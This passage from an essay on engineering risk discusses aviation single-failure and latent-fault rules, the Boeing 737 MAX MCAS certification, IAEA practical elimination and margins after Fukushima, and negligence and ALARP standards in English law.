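The second requirement applies only to the catastrophic class. The manufacturer has to assume that any one element, component or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the aircraft survives. Early regulators already looked for single faults. The FAA added probabilities in 1982, when aircraft had so many critical systems that engineers needed a way to judge combinations of failures. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which announced the latest revision of the rule, the ban on catastrophic single failures was accidentally left out of section 25.1309 in 1970. Manufacturers kept following it anyway, and the revision restored it.

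### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA calls a failure extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, turn this into a number. The aircraft of a modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in total, and an average flight lasts about 90 minutes. At the top of that range, the type flies

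10⁹ flights × 1.5 hours = 1.5 × 10⁹ hours

A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would happen 1.5 times on average in 1.5 billion hours, and 0.15 times in 150 million hours, the bottom of the range. So one in a billion per hour is roughly the highest rate at which we can expect a failure never to happen, and it is a little too high for the most successful aircraft types.

British regulators reached the same figure by different reasoning in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. (The International Federation of Airworthiness compares this with a human life of 100 years, or about 876,000 hours.) They estimated that aircraft system failures caused a tenth of these accidents, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed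 there were at most a hundred catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure of a hundred is arbitrary, according to the European guidance as restated by Sofema Aviation Services (2024).

The two derivations are not very consistent. If an aircraft type had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would cause 150 accidents in 1.5 billion hours. The limit is tolerable only if most of the conditions are far less likely than it allows. The FAA explains that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under both requirements have proved acceptably safe in service. It also does not treat the number as sufficient, so a manufacturer who calculates 10⁻⁹ still fails if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

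### One part or two

Suppose a manufacturer designs a flight control with a single metal link, and the aircraft will crash if the link breaks. Engineers estimate that it will break once in ten billion hours, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is ten times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the design still violates the rule because a single failure would cause a crash.

A rival manufacturer uses two independent links, either of which can do the job alone. Each breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so each is a hundred thousand times less reliable than the single link. On a one-hour flight, the chance that both break is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of a crash is the same as before, but this design passes. (On a ten-hour flight, each link has a 10⁻⁴ chance of breaking, so the chance that both do is 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. That only just meets the limit.)

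Requiring a second failure makes a crash more distant. If one failure were enough, a crash would be as close as the explosion of the lottery bomb. When two are needed, the aircraft can still fly after the first. The rule measures closeness by the number of independent failures that still have to occur, a unit that rankings of possible worlds lack. The unit is crude, since a cracked bolt and a burnt-out computer both count as one. Regulators sometimes ask manufacturers to plan for more than one failure. For example, EASA requires them to consider the loss of any two hydraulic systems if the aircraft depends on its flight controls to prevent flutter, a violent vibration of the wings or tail.

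The second link also protects against a wrong estimate of the failure rate, because someone will notice the mistake. Consider a fleet that flies a million hours a year. Mechanics should find about 20 broken links a year, and if the true failure rate is ten times higher than engineers estimated, they will find 200. An error of that size raises the risk of a crash a hundredfold with two links and only tenfold with one, but with two links a crash is still likely only once a century. The single link should break once in 10,000 years of such flying. If it has a flaw that nobody thought of and the true rate is 10⁻⁶ an hour, it will break about once a year, and the first sign of the mistake will be a crash. Testing cannot confirm the single link's failure rate beforehand, because the test would have to run for billions of hours.

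The warning from Ord and colleagues about flawed arguments applies to both designs. An airline can check the figure of 10⁻⁵ for one link against its own records. The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ for two links also depends on the links failing independently, which is harder to check.

A manufacturer may leave a single failure out of the assessment if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it "simply would not occur". The FAA forbids using probabilistic methods to make this judgment. By this standard, a manufacturer could leave out a marble tunneling through a floor but not a lottery win, however unlikely the win. Aviation regulators already separate failures that are merely rare from those that are remote in the philosophers' sense, although they rely on expert agreement to distinguish them. The manufacturer also need not assess a single failure in combination with weather or operating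 conditions that are extremely remote.

### Hidden faults

Two links keep an aircraft two failures away from a crash only while both are intact. Suppose each link breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the second is hidden behind a panel, where mechanics inspect it every 1,000 flight hours. The chance that the second link is already broken rises from zero just after an inspection to about 1 per cent just before the next, and averages 0.5 per cent. If the first link breaks while the second is broken, the aircraft crashes. The average probability of a crash is therefore 0.005 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit of 10⁻⁹. Inspecting the second link every 20 hours would bring the average down to the limit.

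Even then, the average would not show how flights differ. On most of them both links would be sound, but on about one in ten thousand, passengers would be flying with a single link and no warning. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it happens. Until 2024, the US rule let manufacturers deal with latent failures through the average alone.

Lauda Air Flight 004 crashed in 1991 after a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, deployed in the air. The FAA attributes the accident to a latent failure combined with one other failure. Regulators then ordered a third lock for the reverser, so that three things would have to fail instead of two.

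The 2024 revision requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise to keep the time they stay hidden as short as possible. Stricter conditions apply where two failures would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- The manufacturer must show that further protection, such as a third lock or a sensor that detects the hidden fault, is impractical.
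- With the hidden fault already present, the probability of a catastrophe from the remaining failures must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- For each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the hidden faults that could combine with it must have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The combination must still meet the limit of 10⁻⁹. A design that only just met both new limits would have a combined probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸, so it has to be about ten times better on one of them.

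An example in the FAA's guidance shows what the new conditions add. A hidden fault arises at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the guidance gives it a probability of 0.004. The second failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours. The product is 10⁻⁹, which meets the old standard, but the design does not meet the new conditions because it would spend too much time one failure away from catastrophe. In another combination, the hidden fault has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the product is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the design is still unacceptable because the second failure happens at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice the rate allowed once the hidden fault is present.

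These conditions limit how often an aircraft comes close to a catastrophe and how probable the last step is when it does. They depend on somebody carrying out the inspections. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after a screw assembly that controlled the aircraft's pitch wore out for lack of lubrication. Under the revised rule, the inspections and maintenance that an assessment relies on are a binding condition of the aircraft's certificate.

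### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification even though one faulty sensor could set off a chain of events that ended in a crash. This happened twice within five months. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing had assessed the system involved. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US accident investigator.)

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for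 this angle, but a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing classed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake and moving the stabilizer as far as it could as "major". A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault, so under Boeing's classification, a design that relied on one sensor did not break the rule. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator, and kept the same classification.

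The classification depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and could counter it by using the controls normally, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the pressure on the controls and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure. FAA guidance supported these assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the guidance included an expectation that pilots would respond within three seconds.

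In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have done and observed how the pilots reacted. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not have to deal with the warnings that a real sensor fault would also have set off. These included the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker activated as the aircraft took off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected. All 189 people on board died.

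On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself, switched off its electric motor and landed safely. That flight was already close to a crash, because only the crew's diagnosis prevented one.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The flight data suggest that this crew also switched off the motor, but the stabilizer was still forcing the nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, someone apparently switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

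The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights had responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. According to KALW (2019), it also found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had evaluated how the combination of alerts might affect pilots. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that Boeing's assumptions were wrong and inconsistent with the "major" classification. According to The Phnom Penh Post, it called the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate" and noted that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had mentioned the system. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) adds that the faulty sensor was a replacement that had not been calibrated properly.

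Boeing had in effect counted the pilots as a second safeguard. But they were not an independent one, because the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also filled the cockpit with alarms, which made the pilots less able to stop it. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, the rule would have forbidden it to rely on one sensor. The weakness was in the earlier decision about which failures the rule covered, which was based on a simulator test that left out the sensor fault.

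The redesign restored the missing step between a single failure and a catastrophe. Shepardson (2019) reported that an FAA official told Congress MCAS would no longer operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But the FAA still thinks crew errors can't be given a probability. If the warning seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. A reviewer who misjudges the warning or the workload could repeat the original mistake.

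### Cost and common causes

The single-failure rule does not let a manufacturer argue that a second link costs too much for the lives it would save, and an economist could object to that. If the single link really breaks at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, it will cause on average 0.15 accidents in 1.5 billion hours, or about 30 deaths if each aircraft carries 200 people. If a second link adds 50,000 dollars to the lifetime cost of each of 20,000 aircraft, the manufacturer spends a billion dollars to save 30 lives, or about 33 million dollars per life. The same money might save more people if airlines spent it on training.

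The calculation depends on the figure of 10⁻¹⁰, which nobody can check. If the true rate is a hundred times higher, the second link prevents about 15 accidents and costs a hundredth as much per life saved. The rule protects against such errors, although it also forces manufacturers to pay for some backups they don't need.

Cost does enter the rule elsewhere. Section 25.1309 leaves some failures, such as burst engine rotors and debris from a broken propeller, to separate rules. Manufacturers have to eliminate latent failures only where this is practical. The FAA first proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for nearly all significant latent failures. After manufacturers and foreign regulators objected, it kept the limit as a requirement only for catastrophes that two failures could cause. Extra precautions can also make an aircraft less safe. If a limit would require mechanics to do invasive work between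 flights, the FAA accepts a longer maintenance interval, because they are more likely to make mistakes then than in a proper workshop.

The FAA found that the 2024 revision would cost manufacturers nothing extra, because they already followed the European rule or did the same things voluntarily. We can't infer from this whether the practice is worth its price, because the finding covers only the cost of writing existing practice into US law.

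A more serious objection is that a common cause, such as a bad batch of steel, may break both links on the same flight. If one break in a hundred has a cause that also breaks the other link, the probability of a crash is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times what the manufacturer calculated by assuming that the links break independently. The probability stays within 10⁻⁹ per hour only if no more than one break in 10,000 has a common cause.

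The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two components could fail for the same reason, their failures therefore count as one. To show independence, engineers look at what lies close together in each area of the aircraft, at outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and at mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect both components.

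The definition puts the burden of proof in the right place, but engineers can only examine the shared causes they think of. Shared causes are especially hard to find in software. If two flight computers run the same program, a bug that crashes one can crash the other at the same moment, so the second computer protects the aircraft only against hardware faults. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on a disciplined development process to keep errors out.

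## Severe nuclear accidents that a design must practically eliminate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly requires each group of safety systems at a nuclear plant to keep working after any one failure within it. But one flood or earthquake can disable many components at once, and a reactor accident can contaminate land far outside the plant. Nuclear regulators therefore also plan for accidents in which the safety systems have already failed.

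The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) sets out what a design must achieve in each kind of accident. The IAEA's standards don't bind its member states, but most states use them in their own regulations.

### How regulators sort accidents

| Category | Example | Worst outcome the IAEA accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis accident | A cooling pipe breaks and the emergency pumps take over | Little or no release of radioactive material, and no need for protective action outside the plant |
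| Design extension condition | The plant loses its normal and standby power, or the core melts | A release small enough that protective action in a limited area, for a limited time, is sufficient |
| Accident that the design must "practically eliminate" | The reactor vessel bursts and breaks open the building around it | None |

The safety systems must be able to control every design basis accident. Such accidents are typically expected less than once in a hundred years of running one reactor (below 10⁻² per reactor-year). When analysing them, designers assume unfavourable starting conditions and the single failure that would weaken the safety systems most.

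Design extension conditions are more severe than design basis accidents or involve additional failures. Engineers used to call all such conditions beyond-design-basis accidents, and they did not design the safety systems of older plants to handle them. In 2012, the IAEA added some of them to its design requirements. For these, designers may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, and the equipment needs less duplication. But designers must assume that the core melts, however unlikely they have made this, and show that the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) would still hold.

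The last category covers accidents that would cause an early or large radioactive release and that no reasonable measure could contain once they had begun. A release is early if it would happen too soon for evacuation or other protective measures to be fully effective, and large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough. The IAEA still requires an emergency plan even when a designer has practically eliminated these accidents, because "there will remain a possibility that an accident could happen".

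### Two ways to eliminate an accident

The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) gives designers two ways to establish that a severe accident has been practically eliminated. They can show that the accident is physically impossible, or they can show "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA prefers physical impossibility but concedes that designers can seldom show it. An argument for physical impossibility has to rest on the laws of nature, so it cannot depend on what operators do or on equipment that has to start up or move.

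Some accidents are impossible in one type of reactor and only unlikely in another. If a core melts while the cooling system is still at high pressure, molten fuel may spray out of the reactor vessel and heat the containment until it breaks. This is physically impossible in a pressurised heavy water reactor, because the fuel sits in many separate tubes, which fail when they get very hot and release the pressure before much of the core can melt. A reactor with one large pressure vessel lacks this protection, so its designers have to add valves that lower the pressure in time, and show that the valves and the operators who open them are highly reliable. The spray can then happen only if the core melts and the attempt to lower the pressure fails.

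The reactor vessel is a harder case because no backup could make up for its failure. If it burst, nothing would hold water around the core, and fragments might break the containment. The vessel therefore resembles the single metal link that the aircraft rule forbids. The IAEA still accepts it if the manufacturer chooses suitable materials, keeps the metal as free of defects as possible, and makes sure it can tolerate the defects that remain. The operator must also know how defects grow, monitor for leaks, and inspect the vessel throughout its life.

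In effect, the IAEA looks for several steps that must happen before a single component fails. A sound vessel would not burst without warning, because a defect would first have to form, grow and escape several inspections. The aircraft rule counts components, so it would miss these steps. But the steps protect the public only if engineers have understood every way the metal can weaken.

### Why a low probability is not enough

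The requirements give no figure for "extremely unlikely", and national regulators decide whether to set one. In *Considerations on the Application of the IAEA Safety Requirements* (2016), IAEA staff and outside experts expect that new designs can keep the frequency of early or large releases below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, counting only accidents that start inside the plant. Where a regulator has set a target, the target applies to all such accidents together, so a designer can't split one accident into ten variants and compare each with the full target.

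Meeting the target is still not sufficient. Suppose that a reactor's core would melt once in 100,000 years of operation, and that the containment would then fail one time in ten. A large release would have a frequency of 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per year. Now suppose that another designer claims a core melt only once in a million years but does nothing to protect the containment from one. The frequency of a large release is the same, but the IAEA would reject the second design because a low probability of melting does not justify leaving out protection against its effects.

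One reason for this policy is that engineers know too little about what happens in a melting core to trust a calculated frequency on its own, so they have to vary their assumptions and check that the conclusion still holds. Another is that a target could become an excuse to stop adding safeguards, even when a further one would be reasonably practicable. British law also uses this test of cost. Pritchard's view that operators must do more than make a disaster unlikely is therefore close to existing policy, although the IAEA gives engineering reasons rather than a theory of risk.

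According to the 2016 report, it may be impossible to show for some natural hazards that an event severe enough to cause a large release happens less than once in a million years. Data are lacking even for events that happen once in 10,000 years, the level designers normally use for natural hazards.

If a certain flood occurred on average three times in 1,000 years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in a given millennium. A thousand years of records without such a flood therefore cannot rule out a rate of 3 × 10⁻³ per year with more than 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ per year with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years of records without one. A claim of a lower rate than the records support relies on a geological model, which may be wrong.

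### Cliff edges and margins

For these hazards, the IAEA considers what would happen if conditions were somewhat worse than expected, rather than how frequent the hazards are. It defines a cliff-edge effect as severely abnormal plant behaviour that follows an abrupt change in the plant's state after only a small deviation in some condition. Warm seawater usually has no such effect, since each extra degree makes cooling slightly less efficient. Floods often do, because a rise of 20 centimetres may take water from below a doorstep, where it does no harm, to every electrical cabinet on the ground floor.

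Designers must leave an adequate margin before any cliff edge. The IAEA's 2016 report proposes a definition of a margin that applies to any physical quantity:

margin = value at which the equipment fails − actual value in the plant

Engineers can also express the margin as a ratio. Countries with low or moderate earthquake activity commonly check that the core would survive shaking about 50 per cent stronger than the design earthquake. If engineers designed a plant for a ground acceleration of 0.2 g, for instance, they would check it at 0.3 g. They don't always have to find the cliff edge, as long as they can show that it lies beyond the margin.

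This tests how close a design is to disaster. The engineer makes one condition worse by a set amount and checks whether disaster follows. The result doesn't depend on how often the worse condition occurs. The test also measures distance more finely than the aircraft rule, which counts failures, because an engineer can measure a margin in metres of water or units of acceleration.

However, the unit works for only one condition at a time. An earthquake may bring both flooding and shaking, and there is no way to say whether a metre of water is a smaller change than 0.1 g of shaking. The test also doesn't settle how large a margin should be. According to the 2016 report, that depends on how uncertain the hazard estimate is, how much warning operators would have, whether other hazards might strike at the same time, and how many safeguards the event could disable together. The uncertainty makes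 probability relevant again, because a designer who knows little about local floods has to allow for a wider range of heights.

### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. According to Power Magazine, the plant's main protection against a tsunami was placing critical equipment above the height of the design tsunami. The figures below are in metres above the local sea-level reference.

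| Level at Fukushima Daiichi | Height |
|---|---|
| Strip of land along the shore | 4 m |
| Design tsunami | 5.7 m |
| Ground around the main buildings | About 10 m |
| Possible tsunami in TEPCO's own 2008 study | More than 10 m |
| Tsunami of 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* gives the design height. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* reports marks of water 14 to 15 metres high and 4 to 5 metres deep around the main buildings, which puts the ground level at about 10 metres. The ground was once higher, but the American Nuclear Society notes that TEPCO had permission to excavate the site to make it easier to bring in equipment from the port.

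TEPCO reported that the earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant nearly as hard as its designers had allowed for. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, a failure that emergency generators are meant to cover. The tsunami then flooded the buildings. According to a news story reposted by ICSF, the IAEA's final report on the accident found that the diesel generators, the battery rooms and the switchgear, which distributes power around the plant, all lacked protection against such a flood. Several reactors lost power and cooling, and three of them melted down.

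Multiplying the separate failure rates of these safeguards would have badly understated how often they fail together, as it would for aircraft links that can break from a common cause. If a flood that disables all of them occurs once in a thousand years, they will fail together at least that often, however reliable each one is without a flood.

The flood also disrupted the order in which the safeguards were meant to work. Nuclear designers arrange protection in successive levels, each a backup for the one before, a practice they call defence in depth. The plant should first avoid faults, then correct them, then control accidents, then limit the damage from a melted core, and finally protect people outside. But an external hazard can strike the levels in any order, as the IAEA noted in its 2016 report. At Fukushima the flood cut the power that several levels needed, and the original design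 did not take severe accidents into account.

The main error was in the design tsunami height of 5.7 metres, so a larger percentage margin above it would not necessarily have helped. The main buildings stood 4.3 metres above that height, a margin of about 75 per cent. If regulators had applied the 50 per cent margin used for earthquakes, they would have checked the plant against a wave of 8.6 metres, which would have flooded the shore strip but not the ground around the main buildings. The real wave was about two and a half times the design height.

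Fukushima Daini, ten kilometres along the coast, also faced a tsunami higher than the 5.2 metres it was designed for. TEPCO later found that the water had reached 6.5 to 7 metres along the shore but had flooded only part of the main building area. None of the reactors melted. The outcome therefore depended on whether the water reached the cliff edge, not merely on whether it exceeded the design height.

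### Whether the flood was rare, close or both

There was good reason to think such a flood was rare. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami were the largest in Japan's recorded history. TEPCO attributes both to several earthquakes that combined along a zone about 500 kilometres long. Japan's method for setting a design height did not allow for several faults rupturing together, according to an industry study described by Power Magazine.

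But "the largest on record" is weak evidence of a very low rate, for the reason already given. Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima* cites IAEA investigators who concluded that TEPCO had underestimated the earthquake hazard because it ignored older historical data. Even a once-in-a-thousand-years flood has about a 4 per cent chance of occurring during forty years of operation.

How close the plant was to disaster depended on how likely the sea was to flood the site and on what a flood would do to the plant. An inspector could have judged the second from the site drawings, without estimating how often tsunamis occur. The generators, batteries and switchgear had no separate protection, so once water rose above the ground around the main buildings, the plant would lose power without any further independent failure.

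It is harder to judge how close the wave itself was. At 14 metres, it was far above the design figure of 5.7 metres, and an engineer who trusted that figure would have called such a wave remote. But nothing prevented several stretches of fault from slipping together instead of one. If "close" means that something could easily happen, the wave was close, but only someone who knew enough geology to doubt the official method could have said so.

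According to the Greenpeace report, TEPCO told the regulator four days before the accident that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could hit the plant, a warning that came from an in-house study of 2008. Such a wave would have been higher than the ground around the main buildings, so by that estimate the plant had no margin. The flood was probably rare, but from 2008 at the latest TEPCO had evidence that it was also close.

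Ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster, and some warnings that companies receive turn out to be wrong. A preliminary study might not have justified an expensive sea wall, but cheaper precautions, such as watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground, would have made sense even if the study had only a modest chance of being right. According to the story reposted by ICSF, the IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures after its tsunami estimates rose, and that the regulator did not demand prompt action. The Japan Times (2015) reports that the IAEA also faulted the company for not fully evaluating the plant's weaknesses with a probabilistic safety assessment. Such an assessment can show regulators where a plant is weak, even if they refuse to rely on probability alone.

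### The objection that a larger wave is always possible

A higher wave is always conceivable, however high a designer builds. If regulators demand a margin of three metres above the design height, critics can ask about a wave four metres above it. Making the top of the margin the new design height only restarts the argument, and each extra metre costs more than the last and prevents fewer floods.

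Some engineers choose a very rare event and design for it. The American Nuclear Society says that US plants can withstand the worst natural events of roughly the last 10,000 years, and concludes that a flood so far beyond the design should not happen there. But if such an event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred independent sites will see something worse over sixty years of operation. Most of these events might exceed the design only slightly, but a plant with a cliff edge just above its design height could not survive even a slightly higher flood.

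For hazards beyond the design level, the IAEA asks for an adequate margin only for the equipment that ultimately prevents an early or large release, such as the containment, the alternative power supply and the systems that cool a melted core. The rest of the plant may be damaged beyond repair. To survive a flood wave larger than the design level, this equipment could be placed above the height of the wave or behind watertight doors.

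For still worse cases, the operator needs a way to recover lost functions. The IAEA requires connection points for portable generators and for pumps that can cool the containment and refill the pool that holds used fuel. It advises operators to consider storing this equipment away from the reactors, so that one flood does not destroy both. Operators must show that their staff can connect the equipment in time, even if the roads are damaged. If the batteries would last eight hours and connecting a generator takes five, the operator has three hours to spare. According to the IAEA, several countries reassessed their plants against extreme natural events after Fukushima and added backup power and water.

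This answers much of the objection. A higher wave may still overwhelm the main safety systems, but it no longer leads straight to a large release, because the operator has time and equipment to respond. Under the IAEA's approach, the consequences increase less abruptly with wave height, and the approach doesn't require knowing how high the next wave will be.

The reply gives no stopping point, though. The IAEA tells designers to add "an adequate margin" when they cannot trust the estimated frequency of a natural hazard, but it gives no general figure, so two regulators could apply the same standard to the same coast and require walls of different heights. The rule also makes no exception for the tsunami that a large asteroid would cause, yet nobody designs a plant for it. The only practical reason to ignore that wave is its low probability, so even a regulator who tests for closeness needs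 a probability to decide when to stop.

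## Small but real risks in negligence law and safety regulation

A low probability and a high cost of prevention are both reasons to leave a failure alone. English judges weigh the two together in negligence cases, where someone who carelessly harms another person has to pay damages. In two cases about accidents that almost nobody would have expected, the judges excused only one of the defendants. The judges in the later case attributed the difference to the cost of prevention.

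### A cricket ball and an oil fire

On 9 August 1947, a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. The ball cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch and travelled almost 100 yards. Two people who had been members of the club for over 30 years agreed that the hit was quite exceptional for that ground. Stone sued the club, and her case reached Britain's highest court.

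In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Porter noted that about six cricket balls had reached the road in 38 years, so the club knew it could happen again. But he thought nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car if every conceivable injury counted as negligence. In his view, injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. The House of Lords found for the club.

The other accident happened in Sydney Harbour in 1951. Engineers on the ship Wagon Mound carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into the water, and it drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two ships. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, took advice and then let it resume. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire and badly damaged the ships. Oil of this kind is extremely hard to light in the open. A piece of hot metal probably fell on something flammable floating in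 the oil, and this burned long enough to ignite the oil around it.

The trial judge decided that such a fire could happen only in very exceptional circumstances, so the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen it. The owners of the damaged ships appealed to the Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Australia, and won. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, reported in 1967, the Privy Council held that a reasonable person would neglect even a very small risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because spilling the oil was an offence and a waste of money, and an alert engineer could have stopped it early at no cost.

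Probability alone does not explain why the two cases ended differently. If one in a thousand of the balls that reached the road hit somebody, six balls in 38 years would mean an injury about once in 6,300 years. Nobody calculated a figure for the fire, but it was also very improbable. Closeness does not explain the difference either, because the cricket injury was, if anything, closer. Once a ball had cleared the fence, an injury required only a passer-by in the wrong place, while the fire required a floating object, something flammable on it, and a piece of hot metal that landed there and kept burning.

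The judges may have had other reasons to excuse the club. *Six and out?*, a legal history of the case, notes that the club, unusually, had no liability insurance, and that people attached great importance to cricket. If the value of cricket affected the outcome, then how much precaution the law requires depends partly on how much a court values the activity. Lord Reid, who delivered the Privy Council's judgment, had little doubt that Stone would have won if the activity that injured her had been unlawful. Bracher (2021), in *No liability for cricket ball injury*, reports that the English High Court reaffirmed the ruling against Stone in 2020, after a ball hit a woman in the eye as she walked through Battersea Park.

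### Real risks and far-fetched ones

The Privy Council's test first separates real risks from far-fetched ones. A risk is far-fetched if a reasonable person would have thought the event physically impossible, or so fantastic that they would have ignored it. A risk is real if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have thought of it and would not have dismissed it. The defendant may ignore a far-fetched risk, but may leave a real one in place only if it is small and a reasonable person who cared about the neighbours' safety would think it right to do so.

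The trial judge assumed that any remote risk is unforeseeable. The Privy Council rejected this, so a defendant cannot escape liability merely by showing that an accident was very improbable. Similarly, aviation regulators let manufacturers disregard a single failure only if it "simply would not occur".

The reasonable person in the test has the knowledge that the job requires. The Privy Council held that the ship's engineer ought to have known that this kind of oil can burn on water, and probably also that it had done so before. The normic account lets a developer leave out a flaw they never discovered. The Privy Council's test is stricter, because the developer would still have to answer for a flaw that a competent engineer would have known about.

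A finding that a risk was far-fetched can also depend on who had a reason to prove otherwise. The wharf's owners had sued over the same fire and lost, because the judge in their case found that nobody on the ship could have been expected to know that the oil could burn on water. Lord Reid explained that the owners had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen it, so should the wharf's manager, who had let the welding resume, and under New South Wales law at the time, his negligence would have defeated the whole claim. A company that writes its own safety case may be just as reluctant to look for evidence that a failure is possible, which is another reason to have an outsider write a risk case.

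The oil spill was an easy case because prevention would have saved money. Most precautions cost money, and the Privy Council did not say how much a company must spend to remove a small but real risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An earlier coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), dealt with costs more directly. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road that miners travelled. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not "reasonably practicable".

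Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner was excused only if the risk was insignificant compared with that sacrifice, a "gross disproportion" between the two. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its policy on this judgment. It expects companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and may reject a safety case that does not show this. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worth taking only if its benefits exceed its cost. Under ALARP, a company must take the precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefits. HSE does not consider whether the company can afford it.

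Usually nobody has to do the calculation, because inspectors compare what a company does with established good practice. The company can depart from that practice only if it shows that its own method is at least as effective. Calculations matter most for new technology and very dangerous plants, where good practice may not exist or may not cover every risk.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds numerical limits, which HSE treats as guidelines. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A risk below the lower limit is "broadly acceptable". A company may run a risk between the two limits if that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

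| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| A single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year | – |

Most industries are well below the upper limits. In 1999–2000, for instance, about one in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

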